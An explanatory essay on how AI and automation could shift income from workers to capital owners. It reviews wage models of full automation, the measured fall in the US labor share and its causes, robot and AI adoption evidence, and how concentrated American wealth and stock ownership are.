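When machines are perfect substitutes for human workers, adding robots is like adding people. A larger population with proportionally more equipment would earn the same wage as before, so wages depend on whether investment in equipment keeps up with the number of robots. Trammell criticizes Korinek and Suh's conclusion that wages would settle at a low level in this case, because it depends on an arbitrary choice about how to extend today's production function.

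The last row can apply even when capital is growing quickly. Suppose one sector uses only robots, and another combines workers with tools and pays a third of its income to capital. Each time robot productivity doubles, investors move capital out of tools until both sectors earn the same return, and the wage falls by 29 percent. To keep wages steady, technology that makes workers more productive would have to improve half as fast as the robots.

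Restrepo (2025) reaches a firmer conclusion in *We Won't be Missed*. Once AI can do everything and computing power keeps growing, he argues, the economy automates all bottleneck work, meaning work that growth requires, such as producing energy or advancing science. Any bottleneck task left to a fixed number of people would hold back the rest of the economy. Some supplementary work, which growth does not require, such as hospitality or crafts, may stay human.

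A worker's labor is then worth what it would cost to do the same work with computing power. If software needs $40 of computing to do an hour of an accountant's work, no employer will pay the accountant more than $40 for that hour. Wages stay positive but stop growing with output, and labor's share of income falls toward zero as computing expands.

By Restrepo's figures, this shift could take a large expansion in computing. He puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and all the world's computers at about 10^21. Even on the low estimate, eight billion brains have 80,000 times the computers' capacity, so by this measure labor could still earn most income. If computing reached the 10^54 operations he cites as a long-run possibility, labor's share would be less than a trillionth of a trillionth. The shift would come much sooner if software needs less computing than a brain does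 for the same work.

Restrepo also proves that total wages would be higher than before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive market their total wages outside the zone can't be lower than the value of that output. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that this helps today's workers, because the proof starts from an economy with no automation, and today's economy is already partly automated. The proof also fails if the zone needs scarce resources and AI companies would outbid the workers for them. Restrepo acknowledges this, though he expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy. Higher total wages also don't protect every worker. If computing is already plentiful when machines take over the last task a person's skills are good for, that person's wage drops suddenly in Restrepo's model.

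### Could people remain a bottleneck?

All of this assumes that labor stops being necessary. If some essential work still required people, cheap AI would make that work more valuable, and people would spend a growing part of their income on it. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and Trammell and Patel accept that it could raise labor's share of income.

Physical work may be a bottleneck that protects workers' wages for a time. Marginal Revolution's *A new economic model of AI and automation* (2026) quotes a paper in which AI automates thinking first, because the price of AI falls faster than the price of physical equipment, and workers move into physical jobs. Extra intelligence adds less and less while physical work remains scarce. In the paper's main simulation, wages rise at first and later fall as automation continues.

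Trammell and Patel answer that if machines able to replace people are possible at some price, growing wages will eventually make them worth building. Their argument also needs only an acceptable substitute for each job, so a few jobs that stay human would not matter. In an exchange quoted in *Dos Capital*, a post on the blog thezvi, Patel says he doesn't see why sports and restaurants would hold up a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that captures a star's energy. This is a good reply about growth in capital, but people could own vast numbers of machines and still spend most of their money on concerts and restaurants.

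Trammell takes up that problem in an essay for the research organization Forethought, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He begins with an example in which machine-made goods can give a person up to ten units of satisfaction and human services at most one. People still end up spending almost everything on human services, because each extra machine-made good adds less satisfaction than the last while the supply of human time stays fixed. With one unit of human services per person, labor receives 12 percent of spending at two units of machine-made goods, 52 percent at five, and 99 percent at ten.

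Standard growth models leave out this possibility because they combine all goods into one "output" and usually assume that people divide their spending the same way however rich they become.

Trammell nevertheless expects the labor share to fall. Other things will stay scarce too, such as natural beaches and patented products, and some people will never have enough of certain goods that machines provide, such as extra years of life. Enjoying human services also takes time. Watching a play takes an evening even if the ticket is free, and that evening becomes more valuable as machine-made entertainment improves.

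Trammell's most persuasive argument concerns new products. Coca-Cola's original drink had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and has under a fifth today, because other companies kept inventing alternatives to the same drink. Trammell also cites Hubmer (2023), who found that richer Americans do spend a larger share of their money on labor-intensive goods, but that new uses for capital have outweighed this in recent decades. Hubmer's evidence covers the whole economy, but the soda comparison is only an analogy, and Trammell grants that people may value a human performer more than an old brand. He adds that if a handful of star entertainers kept the labor share up, ordinary workers' share would shrink anyway.

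### Would capital keep accumulating?

Albrecht, an economist, accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but objects to the inference that the share would approach 100 percent. He sees two ways it could get that high. Machines could replace labor perfectly and make it worthless, or capital could grow without limit while workers still earn something. Trammell's and Restrepo's models suggest that perfect substitution is not enough by itself, because a worker whom a machine can replace is still worth what the machine costs. Both routes therefore depend on capital continuing to accumulate.

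Investors add capital only while its return covers depreciation and the reward that savers want for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3 to 5 percent a year. This can stop accumulation early even when the elasticity is high. Suppose capital is worth three years of output and receives a third of income, so it earns 11 percent before depreciation. With an elasticity of 2, the return falls as capital grows, but never below 3.7 percent. If depreciation is 5 percent and savers want 4, the capital stock stops growing once the return falls to 9 percent. By then capital has not quite doubled, and its share of income has risen only from 33 to 41 percent. For accumulation to continue forever, capital would have to become about 2.4 times as productive.

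AI hardware has to earn a higher return because it goes out of date quickly. Albrecht suggests that depreciation of 30 percent a year is plausible. Adding 3 percent to compensate investors for waiting gives a required return of 33 percent, which capital would have to earn no matter how much of it there was. He therefore thinks capital's share of income could level off at 50, 60 or 70 percent.

The 33 percent hurdle is easier to clear than it looks. Chips lose value because newer ones do more for the same money, and the same progress raises what each new dollar of investment can produce. As long as extra computing has valuable uses, the return on a dollar invested can keep rising while the hurdle stays the same. If progress stops, chips stop going out of date and the hurdle falls. In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, capital earns 40 percent a year after depreciation, which easily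 clears the hurdle, but only because of what they assume about technology.

Land, energy and minerals could still stop capital accumulation, since robots can't multiply them without limit. Trammell and Patel reply that natural resources receive only about 5 percent of world income and that this share shows few signs of rising. But that figure comes from an economy in which labor is scarce, and resources could become the next constraint once it isn't. The day after Albrecht's reply appeared, Trammell added a note to the essay that "full automation" includes the assumption that capital is abundant, which Albrecht had questioned.

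Even if capital's share of income leveled off at 70 percent, as Albrecht thinks possible, someone with average labor income and no capital would receive only 30 percent of mean income.

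## Has income already moved from workers to owners, and is automation the reason?

Workers' share of the income produced by American nonfarm businesses fell from 63.9 percent at the start of 2000 to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026. That is a large drop in a share that economists long treated as nearly constant, though it is still far above the 5 percent or less that some models of full automation imply. Part of the fall comes from how statisticians count income, and economists disagree about how much of the rest comes from automation.

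### The American record

The two figures belong to a series that the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the government's labor data agency, has kept since 1947. The agency's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives 52.8 percent as the lowest level on record. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* gives the starting point in 2000.

The labor share stayed around 63 percent through the late twentieth century, according to Liberty Street Economics' *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a post by researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The share began falling in the early 2000s, dropped sharply in the global financial crisis, steadied in the 2010s and fell another 1.6 percentage points after the pandemic.

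Most of the fall in labor's share came before modern AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) expresses the same series as an index with the 2017 average at 100. The index fell from 94.4 in the second quarter of 2026 to 93.7 in the third. Since 94.4 corresponds to a share of 52.8 percent, the share in 2017 was about 56 percent. It had therefore fallen by about 8 of the 11 points by 2017, five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

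The latest figures can still change as new data arrive. In June, Scheid (2026) reported a record low of 54.1 percent. In August, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) showed a first-quarter figure of 53.7 percent.

Between 2017 and the second quarter of 2026, hourly compensation in the business sector rose 9.5 percent after inflation, less than half the 20.2 percent increase in output per hour.

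Jared Bernstein, an economist who served in the Biden administration, gives a simple rule for reading such figures in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*:

> growth of the labor share = growth of hourly pay − inflation − growth of productivity

The rule shows why one bad quarter is poor evidence about automation, since an oil shock can also shift income from workers to owners. In the second quarter of 2026, hourly pay in the business sector grew at an annual rate of 2.4 percent, productivity at 1.2 percent, and the prices of what businesses produced at 7.4 percent. The labor share therefore fell at a rate of about 6 percent a year, and prices contributed about six times as much to the fall as productivity. Gregory Daco, the chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, blamed oil for the inflation of that spring and summer, according to *'I don't think there's a floor'* (Roytburg,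 2026).

### Why the official measures differ

A simpler calculation from the Commerce Department's figures produces a lower number. It divides employees' pay and benefits by gross domestic income, which is all the income that production in the country generates. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) reports that this share fell from 58 percent in 1980 to 51.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025. A year later it was 49.6 percent. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) adds that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

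The two measures cover different parts of the economy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves out government, nonprofits, farms and owner-occupied housing, so its series covers about 76 percent of GDP. Leaving out government and nonprofits lowers the labor share, because most of the income they generate is pay. Leaving out owner-occupied housing raises it, because statisticians count the estimated rent that owners in effect pay themselves as income, and almost all of that is capital income.

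The two measures also differ in how they count self-employed people's income. A plumber who owns a van and tools earns something for the work and something for the equipment, but tax records show only one sum. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that the self-employed earn the same hourly pay as employees in their sector and counts that amount as labor income. The Commerce ratio includes all of the plumber's income in the total but none of it in pay.

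The American national accounts for 2019, reproduced in Karabarbounis's *Perspectives on the Labor Share* (2023), show how much such choices matter. Employees received $11.4 trillion of a GDP of $21.5 trillion. That GDP included $1.5 trillion of taxes on production (after subsidies), $1.6 trillion of self-employment income and $3.5 trillion of depreciation, the wear and obsolescence of capital.

| What total income includes | Labor share in 2019 |
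|---|---|
| All of GDP | 53% |
| GDP without taxes on production | 57% |
| The same, without self-employment income | 62% |
| The same, without depreciation | 76% |

Karabarbounis prefers to split self-employment income between labor and capital in the same proportions as the rest of the economy, which has the same effect as leaving it out of the total. He sees no reason why production should work differently in a business that is not incorporated. All four rows describe the same workers and the same pay, so it may be correct to say either that American workers get half of the country's income or that they get three quarters.

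### How much of the fall is bookkeeping?

A different definition changes the level of the share, but it changes the trend only if the disputed item has grown or shrunk over time. Economists have found several such items.

Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013) estimated in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* that about a third of the fall in the official labor share up to that time came from a growing understatement of what the self-employed earn for their work. Karabarbounis's preferred measure does not use the official method and still shows a fall of about 7 percentage points between the end of World War II and 2022.

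**Business owners' pay.** Changes in American tax law made it cheaper for many firms to reorganize so that their earnings go on the owners' personal tax returns. A doctor who owns a practice can then take some of the pay for treating patients as profit, which the national accounts record as capital income. As Bernstein explains, the economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick attribute about a third of the fall in the labor share to this relabeling. Most of the missing labor income is in professional services, finance and health care, where the owner and the worker are often the same person.

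**Depreciation.** Businesses now own more software and computers, which wear out or go out of date faster than buildings do. Replacing them takes a growing part of gross income, which lowers labor's share of gross income even if workers and owners divide the rest as before. If labor always gets 76 percent of income after depreciation, and depreciation rises from 15 to 19 percent of gross income, labor's share of gross income falls from about 65 to 62 percent. Owners are no better off in that case, because their larger share only replaces worn-out equipment. Karabarbounis still prefers the gross measure, partly because statisticians have to estimate depreciation and often get it wrong.

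Rognlie found that housing accounts for the whole long-term rise in capital's share of income, after depreciation, in large developed countries as a group. But housing can't explain much of the fall in labor's share in the United States since 2000, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics already excludes owner-occupied homes from its measure.

**Software and research.** *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng, 2020) attributes the entire long-run decline in the US labor share to a change in how the national accounts treat software, research and similar products. Statisticians used to count spending on these as a running cost and now count it as investment.

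If a firm sells goods for 100 and pays wages of 60, including 10 to programmers who write software for its own use, its income under the old rules is 100 and the labor share is 60 percent. Under the new rules the software also counts as an asset worth 10 that the firm has produced, so its income is 110. The extra 10 counts as income for the owners, and the labor share falls to about 55 percent, although nobody's pay has changed. As spending on software and research grows, the gap between the two measures of the labor share widens.

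The fall is still real, because the owners in the example have a new asset that will earn them money later. Karabarbounis makes a similar point about economists who leave all investment out of income, noting that money a company reinvests still makes its shareholders richer. The new rules fit an AI company quite well, since its researchers' wages pay for a model that belongs to the shareholders.

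The price of output includes sales taxes and customs duties, which go to neither workers nor owners. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts these taxes in output, so a rise in tariffs lowers its labor share. If they rise by 1 percent of output and nothing else changes, a labor share of 53 percent falls by half a point. Joel Prakken's *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (Haver Analytics, 2026) excludes them. The adjusted share fell from about 69 percent in 2000 to 61 percent in 2022, then stopped falling. Removing taxes therefore eliminates the recent decline but leaves a large earlier one. Prakken's data end in the first quarter of 2026, just before the official series dropped to its two lowest readings.

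These corrections can't be added up, because several overlap and economists estimated them on different series and for different periods. Their sum would exceed the whole fall. The doctor's relabeled pay never moved from work to capital, and extra depreciation makes no owner richer. But software that a company owns gives its shareholders a larger claim on future income, so that part of the fall is a real shift toward owners. Corrections for tax and self-employment leave a fall of 7 or 8 points, and corrections for relabeled pay and depreciation would shrink it further. The real shift is therefore probably smaller than the official 11 points but well above zero.

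### Other countries

Karabarbounis estimates that labor's share of income has fallen about 6 percentage points worldwide since 1980, with declines in most countries of Europe and Asia and in emerging markets. *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, an earlier paper by Karabarbounis and Neiman, found declines within the large majority of countries and industries. Declines in so many countries suggest a common cause, such as cheaper computers or freer trade, and weaken explanations that rely only on American law or politics.

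In *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-Housing) Labor Share*, Gutiérrez and Piton (2020) dispute that the fall in labor's share of income is global. American statistics on corporations leave out most housing, but those of many other countries include some of it, along with some self-employed people. After adjusting for these differences, Gutiérrez and Piton found a clear fall in the United States but no general decline across the other large advanced economies. If they are right, technology can't be the whole explanation, because French and German firms buy the same machines. The difference would have to come from how American firms use them, or from American markets and institutions.

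### Cheaper machines, bigger firms and weaker bargaining

Karabarbounis and Neiman offer the explanation closest to automation. They argue that advances in information technology made investment goods cheaper relative to consumer goods, so firms shifted from labor toward capital. They attribute roughly half of the global decline in labor's share of income to this, even after allowing for other causes such as rising profits.

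The argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, which Karabarbounis and Neiman put at about 1.25 by comparing countries where investment goods became cheaper at different speeds. If capital becomes 25 percent cheaper to use and the labor share starts at 60 percent, an elasticity of 1.25 lowers the share to 57 percent. With an elasticity of 0.75, firms replace so few workers that they spend less on capital in total, and the labor share rises to 63 percent. Most published estimates of the elasticity are below 1, including the large review that Trammell and Patel cite. Unless the cross-country estimate captures something that other studies miss, cheaper capital explains little of the fall in the labor share.

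The task model described above avoids this problem. In that model, inventions that move tasks from people to machines lower the labor share regardless of the elasticity of substitution between existing machines and workers.

Another explanation is that sales have shifted to the most productive firms, which tend to have high profit margins and pay out a small part of their income as wages. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) examines this shift using US economic census records since 1982. As customers moved to the most productive firms, an industry's labor share fell, even where the typical firm's did not. For example, if ordinary firms pay out 65 percent and the most productive firms 45 percent, and the most productive firms grow from a fifth of the industry to half, the industry's labor share drops from 61 to 55 percent even though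 no firm's share changes. Autor, Dorn and colleagues found that the labor share fell most in the industries where sales became most concentrated.

Researchers at the New York Fed found a pattern compatible with this. They split the economy into fourteen sectors and asked whether the payroll share fell because activity moved toward sectors with lower payroll shares, such as manufacturing, or because the share fell within sectors. In the three periods around the recessions that began in 2001, 2007 and 2020, changes within sectors accounted for essentially all of the fall. This rules out a changing mix of industries as the main explanation. But both a shift from small shops to a giant retailer and automation in every shop would produce this pattern, so the result can't distinguish between them.

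Large firms may also use their position to charge more. Suppose wages make up 66 percent of production costs, counting a normal return on capital as a cost. Workers get 60 percent of income if prices are 10 percent above cost, but 55 percent if prices are 20 percent above cost. Their share falls without any new machines, and Autor and Kausik expect this kind of decline to lower wages.

Profits have grown enough to make this plausible. Between 1980 and the third quarter of 2025, the Commerce measure of labor's share fell 6.6 points, while corporate profits rose from 7.2 to 11.7 percent of income, about two thirds as much. Phillips quotes Michael Feroli of JPMorgan, who found that the return on capital in non-financial companies was unusually high in early 2026 and had jumped to a new level since before the pandemic. If companies had only added more of the same machines, the return should have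 fallen. A rising return better fits market power or weaker bargaining power among workers, though it would also fit inventions that made capital more useful. It could also reflect software and other assets missing from companies' recorded capital.

Workers' weaker bargaining power is hard to separate from companies' market power, because both raise profits. News reports, such as one from GDN Online, usually attribute the fall in labor's share of income to shrinking unions and the move of well-paid factory jobs abroad. But unions had been losing members for decades before labor's share began its long decline, so shrinking unions alone do not explain the timing.

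Bernstein notes that low unemployment usually helped workers push their share of income back up before 2000, but did not in the 2020s. New York Fed researchers, however, think the share's path since the pandemic looks more like the pattern before 2000. In most of those earlier cycles, the share rose during the recession, fell through the recovery and rose again later in the expansion. After the dot-com recession and the global financial crisis, it fell more steeply and never meaningfully rebounded. If the older pattern holds, a rebound may just need more time. The researchers' post appeared in June 2026, before the Bureau of Labor Statistics published its figures for the second and third quarters.

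Karabarbounis considers technology the most plausible root cause of the decline in the labor share, though he acknowledges that other economists may disagree. He thinks information technology and automation worked partly by making capital cheaper and partly by changing which firms dominate their markets. On this view, superstar firms are one of the ways technology lowered the labor share, and much of the dispute is over whether they grew because they were more productive or because they faced less competition.

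### What industrial robots did

It is hard to isolate the effect of automation in national statistics because computers, trade, tax law and unions all changed in the same decades. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, instead compared local labor markets in the United States, some of which specialize in industries that adopted many industrial robots, above all carmaking. They calculated how many robots each region would be expected to receive, given its mix of industries and how quickly those industries adopted robots in several European countries. They used European adoption rates to avoid mistaking local booms and slumps for the effect of robots.

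Between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers lowered a region's employment rate by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77 percent compared with less exposed regions. The national effect is smaller because people across the country can buy the cheaper goods that robots make. After allowing for trade between regions, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate it at 0.2 percentage points of employment and 0.42 percent of wages. Regions that later received many robots had not been doing unusually badly before 1990, which supports the view that robots caused the losses.

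The United States added about one robot per thousand workers in that period, so the national estimates roughly describe the total effect. With about 60 percent of the population employed, a 0.2-point drop in the employment rate means about 0.3 percent fewer jobs. With the wage effect included, total labor income would be about 0.75 percent lower than without the robots. If output had stayed the same, the labor share would have fallen by less than half a point. Robots also raised output, so the effect on the share was probably larger, but industrial robots alone can't account for most of the fall in the American labor share. Software and other machines may have had a much larger effect, which a study of factory robots does not measure.

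*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar design to Germany, which has many more robots per worker than the United States, and found a different effect on jobs. Robots reduced employment in manufacturing, but new jobs in services made up for the whole loss. Workers already at the exposed factories were more likely to keep a job with their employer, often doing new tasks. The harm fell mainly on young people, who found fewer openings in manufacturing.

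The German evidence on the division of income, however, looks less reassuring. *German Robots*, a 2017 version of the study, found that robots raised productivity but not average wages, and so contributed to a fall in workers' share of income. Machine operators with mid-level skills lost earnings, while managers gained. A country can therefore keep its jobs while a growing part of what workers produce goes to owners. Differences in vocational training, unions or workers' legal rights inside firms might explain why German employers retrained workers whom American employers let go.

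### What AI had added by late 2026

Prakken calls a falling labor share the surest sign that AI agents are replacing workers, because agents are close substitutes for people in some occupations and are quickly getting cheaper. In his adjusted series, labor's share was no lower three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. He allows that the total could hide losses in a few exposed sectors, or that the effect needs more time.

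Output per hour grew 2.1 percent a year from late 2019 to mid-2026, faster than the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle but equal to the average since 1947. Daco attributes the productivity gains that widened profit margins to about a decade of ordinary automation, restrained hiring after the pandemic and capital spending, and thinks they largely predate the AI boom. He expects AI to favor large firms at first. In the 1990s a handful of technology companies gained first, then cheaper software spread through the economy and wages rose, but he sees no guarantee that this will happen again. He told Fortune that the labor share could fall below 50 percent.

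Few companies had changed their operations enough for AI to have a large effect. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, used a language model to score AI adoption from the annual reports of America's largest listed companies. Misleading statements in these reports are illegal. In 2025, 11 percent of the companies had built AI deeply into their business and another 10 percent were using it in production. In 2022, 5 percent had reached either stage. Two thirds of the companies at these stages were technology firms.

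Profit margins in the study followed a J-curve, falling at early stages of AI adoption and rising at the deepest. Companies with more AI did not have higher revenue per employee or invest more. Higher profits without higher productivity would be unwelcome, because owners would gain without producing more. But Yu and colleagues report only a correlation, and companies with high margins may simply be the ones that can afford to rebuild their business around AI.

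Studies of employment find an effect on some young workers and little else. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) concludes that AI adoption has outpaced measurable effects on the labor market. The main exception it reports is a study of payroll records, which found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell 13 percent relative to other workers. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) tested, across 198 American industries, whether AI was replacing people who mainly carry out tasks rather than judge the results. If it were, their jobs should have shrunk fastest in industries that already employed many AI specialists, but between 2022 and 2025 they did not.

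Both findings can be true. Companies may hire fewer beginners in exposed jobs across all industries, which a comparison between industries would miss. People in their early twenties also earn a small part of total pay, so even a 13 percent drop in one group would barely move the national labor share.

Layoff announcements are a poor guide to whether AI is replacing workers. Oxford Economics, a consultancy, suggested in a research note that companies were blaming AI for layoffs that really resulted from overhiring (Fortune, January 2026).

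Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr took a similar view of the record at Yale in November. In his *Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality* (2026), he said that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far and that there was significant evidence of it making some workers more productive and creating new occupations. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reported that he also saw early signs of AI replacing workers, especially younger and less experienced ones, in some sectors.

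Barr was more worried about what comes next. If AI companies keep competing, he expects AI to become cheap and available to everyone, as the internet did, and small businesses to benefit. If a few companies win, more income would go to their owners and the labor share would keep falling. According to IANS's *US* (2026), he said the outcome will also depend on workers' bargaining power and on whether AI replaces people or helps them. He did not predict "serious short-term disruptions" in the job market, but he urged the country to prepare for them.

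The evidence above concerns AI doing people's work, but Krugman (2026) argues in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* that the AI boom can hurt workers even if AI replaces nobody, by absorbing money that could support jobs elsewhere. A typical 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion and employs 50 to 150 people once built. The rest of the American economy has about $700,000 of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets per worker, so the same money would support more than 10,000 jobs there.

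Krugman cites an estimate that the largest computing companies will spend over $10 trillion on data centers through 2032. In *AI Versus Everything Else* (2026), he argues that this spending is already pushing out other investment, because in an economy near full employment, extra borrowing by one sector raises interest rates and leaves less for the rest. He calculates that the capital going into data centers will employ ten million fewer workers than it would have elsewhere. He expects this lower demand for workers to reduce wages, not to leave ten million more people unemployed. This is the case in Trammell's table where capital moves from workers' tools to machines that work alone.

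The effect on wages is probably modest. About 160 million Americans have jobs, so the capital for ten million jobs is about 6 percent of the total. If every worker had 6 percent less capital to work with, capital's share of income were a third, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor were 1, wages would be about 2 percent lower.

Two things could make it smaller still. Krugman lists housing construction among the industries the boom hurts most, and a finished house employs almost nobody, so using the average of $700,000 per job overstates the permanent jobs lost there. Much of the equipment also comes from abroad. Roytburg reports that net imports of large computers reached an annual rate of $450 billion in 2026, up from about $50 billion through 2023. To the extent that foreign investors finance those purchases, the purchases take less money away from American factories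 and homes.

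## Who owns the capital, and is ownership becoming more concentrated?

If income moves from wages to capital, a household's gain depends on how much capital it owns and what kind. In the United States, the richest 1 percent of households own almost a third of all wealth and about half of all directly held stocks.

### Wealth and stocks in the United States

The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* estimate each quarter how wealth is divided among U.S. households, combining national totals for each kind of asset with the Survey of Consumer Finances, a sample survey conducted every three years. In the third quarter of 2025, the top 1 percent held 31.7 percent of household wealth after debts, according to FRED's *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%*. *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) gives a newer figure of 32.5 percent, the highest in data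 going back to 1989, and puts the bottom half's share at 2.3 percent. The top 1 percent held about 23 percent in 1989.

Wealth has grown fastest at the very top. Osmonbekov (2026, *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*) reports that the wealth of the top 0.1 percent has more than doubled since 2019, while the rest of the top 1 percent has seen its wealth grow by 68 percent.

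Barr's speech put the top tenth's share at 59 percent, the figure used in the three-tier version of the hundred-person economy, but the accounts imply about 68 percent in late 2025. CBS News reported that the top 1 percent then owned roughly as much as the bottom 90 percent combined. Each group had about 32 percent, which leaves 36 percent for the rest of the top tenth.

Stocks are a better guide than total wealth to who would gain from robots, because companies own most machines. In the third quarter of 2025, the top 1 percent held $28.3 trillion of stocks and mutual funds, according to FRED's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%*. The next 9 percent held $20.9 trillion, according to FRED's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the 90th to 99th*. The bottom half's share was 1.1 percent, according to FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund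 Shares*. International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026) puts the top 1 percent's share at slightly more than half. Together these figures give the following approximate picture:

| Households, ranked by wealth | Share of all wealth | Share of stocks and mutual funds |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 32% | 50% |
| Next 9% | 36% | 37% |
| Next 40% | 30% | 12% |
| Bottom half | 2% | 1% |

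Trammell and Patel estimate that the Gini coefficient of stock ownership is at least 0.9, using 2023 figures in which the top tenth of households own 93 percent of stocks. Those figures may predate the Federal Reserve's March 2024 correction of an error in its stock data. The shares in the table give a coefficient of about 0.87, which is a minimum because the calculation assumes that households within each group own equal amounts of stock.

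If the hundred people in the earlier example owned capital in the same proportions as Americans own stocks, the same tenfold rise in output and fall in the labor share would raise income from 61 to 71 for each of the bottom fifty, from 72 to 335 for each of the middle forty, and from 408 to about 8,300 for each of the top ten. The bottom fifty would gain 16 percent, compared with about 70 percent under Barr's wealth shares.

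Megaw (2026) reports in *Oregon’s Top 1% Take 58% of Capital Gains* that American household wealth rose by a record $12.8 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, including $10.7 trillion from stocks. If the gain on stocks was divided according to the shares in the table, it was about $4 million for each household in the top 1 percent and $1,800 for each household in the bottom half. The true gap was smaller, since some of those stocks are held in pension accounts.

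### How solid is the record?

The Federal Reserve's 2025 survey, published in October 2026, shows less change than the quarterly accounts. The survey report, *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026), found that median family income rose 7 percent after inflation while mean income fell 6 percent, so income inequality decreased slightly. It also describes wealth inequality as "little changed". Bureaucracy Times' *The Fed Calls Wealth Inequality "Little Changed." Its Own Tables Disagree* (2026) objects that the median wealth of the poorest quarter of families fell by 56 percent. Both statements can be true because the poorest quarter own so little that losing half of it, however much that hurts them, hardly changes anyone's share of the total.

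The accounts and the survey differ partly because of how the Federal Reserve builds the accounts. It extrapolates the figures after the third quarter of 2022 from the 2022 survey, and it published those for mid-2026 before the 2025 survey came out. The latest rise to a record is therefore a model estimate, and the evidence for the rise since 2022 is weaker than the evidence for the rise since 1989. The two sources also differ because the survey leaves out the 400 richest Americans on the Forbes list, whom the accounts add back.

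The survey is also the best source on how many families own any stock. *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (Beren, 2026) reports that the share of families with any stock, including through funds and retirement accounts, fell from 58 percent in 2022 to 56 percent in 2025. Only 19 percent owned shares directly. Among those direct owners, the median holding was $30,000 and the mean was $524,300, so a few very large portfolios account for most of the value. The 44 percent of families with no stock would receive nothing from higher profits except through taxes, wages or prices.

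### Homes, pensions and index funds

Homes are the main asset of the middle class, and real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans. Trammell and Patel call a cheap house a form of capital "almost uniquely ill-suited" to a leap in automation. Such a house produces no chips, robots or energy, and it isn't a luxury that the very rich will compete to buy.

Homeowners would be better protected than tenants from a rising cost of living, because rent is a large part of most budgets, but their houses wouldn't give them a share of what machines produce. Robot factories and solar panels might make land more valuable, but space is a small part of what a house buyer pays for. The median American house costs $411,000, which would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of a house's price therefore comes from the building, which wears out, or from being close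 to other people, which would probably matter less when few people commute to work.

Debt adds to the risk of owning a house. A family with a $400,000 house and a $300,000 mortgage has $100,000 in equity, so a 10 percent fall in the house's price would reduce that equity by 40 percent.

Homeowners benefited from the long-term rise in capital's share of income that Rognlie measured, because housing drove it. The argument that homes will be a worse form of capital to own is a forecast about automation, and the historical record doesn't support it so far.

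Capital in pensions is spread much more widely than capital in brokerage accounts. A defined-contribution plan, such as a 401(k), is an individual account that usually holds stock and bond funds. The top 0.1 percent of households own 1.2 percent of the money in such plans, according to FRED's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the Top 0.1%*. Their stocks and mutual funds outside these plans were worth $13.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, nearly a quarter of the total, according to FRED's *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%*. The bottom half's 1.1 percent share of stocks therefore understates its exposure to them, because that figure excludes workplace plans.

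The Investment Company Institute, which represents the fund industry, reports in *ICI Report Shows Mutual Funds Key Driver of Expanding Pool* (2025) that 57 percent of middle-income households owned mutual funds in 2025, up from 43 percent in 2005. An index fund buys a small piece of every large listed company, so its investors don't have to guess which one will win the AI race. But their gains depend on how much they have invested. A family with $20,000 in an index fund would have $200,000 after a tenfold rise in the market, which is a large sum but not a lifetime's income.

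Other pensions give their holders a weaker claim on automated production. A defined-benefit pension promises a fixed payment, so if profits soar, the employer that guaranteed it keeps the gain. Social Security, the American state pension, depends on a tax on wages. Catherine, Miller and Sarin argue in *Social Security and Trends in Wealth Inequality* that if we count future benefits as wealth, the top's share has changed little over three decades, because these benefits make up nearly half of what the bottom 90 percent own. This is a good correction to the historical record, but it may not hold under full automation, since a collapse in labor's share of income would also shrink the tax that pays for the benefits.

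### Who received the growth since 1980

Economists agree less about income than about stocks. Piketty, Saez and Zucman, in *Distributional National Accounts* (2018), divided all of America's national income among adults, including the parts that never appear on tax returns. They found the following growth in average income between 1980 and 2014, after inflation:

| Group of adults | Before taxes and transfers | After taxes and transfers |
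|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 61% | 61% |
| Bottom half | 1% | 21% |
| Next 40% | 42% | 49% |
| Top 10% | 121% | 113% |
| Top 1% | 205% | 194% |

The top 1 percent had about 11 percent of pre-tax income in 1980, so tripling their income gave them more than a third of all the growth. This is the clearest real example of average income rising while the bottom half's income from work and property stood still. Most of the bottom half's 21 percent gain came from the government, much of it as health care rather than cash.

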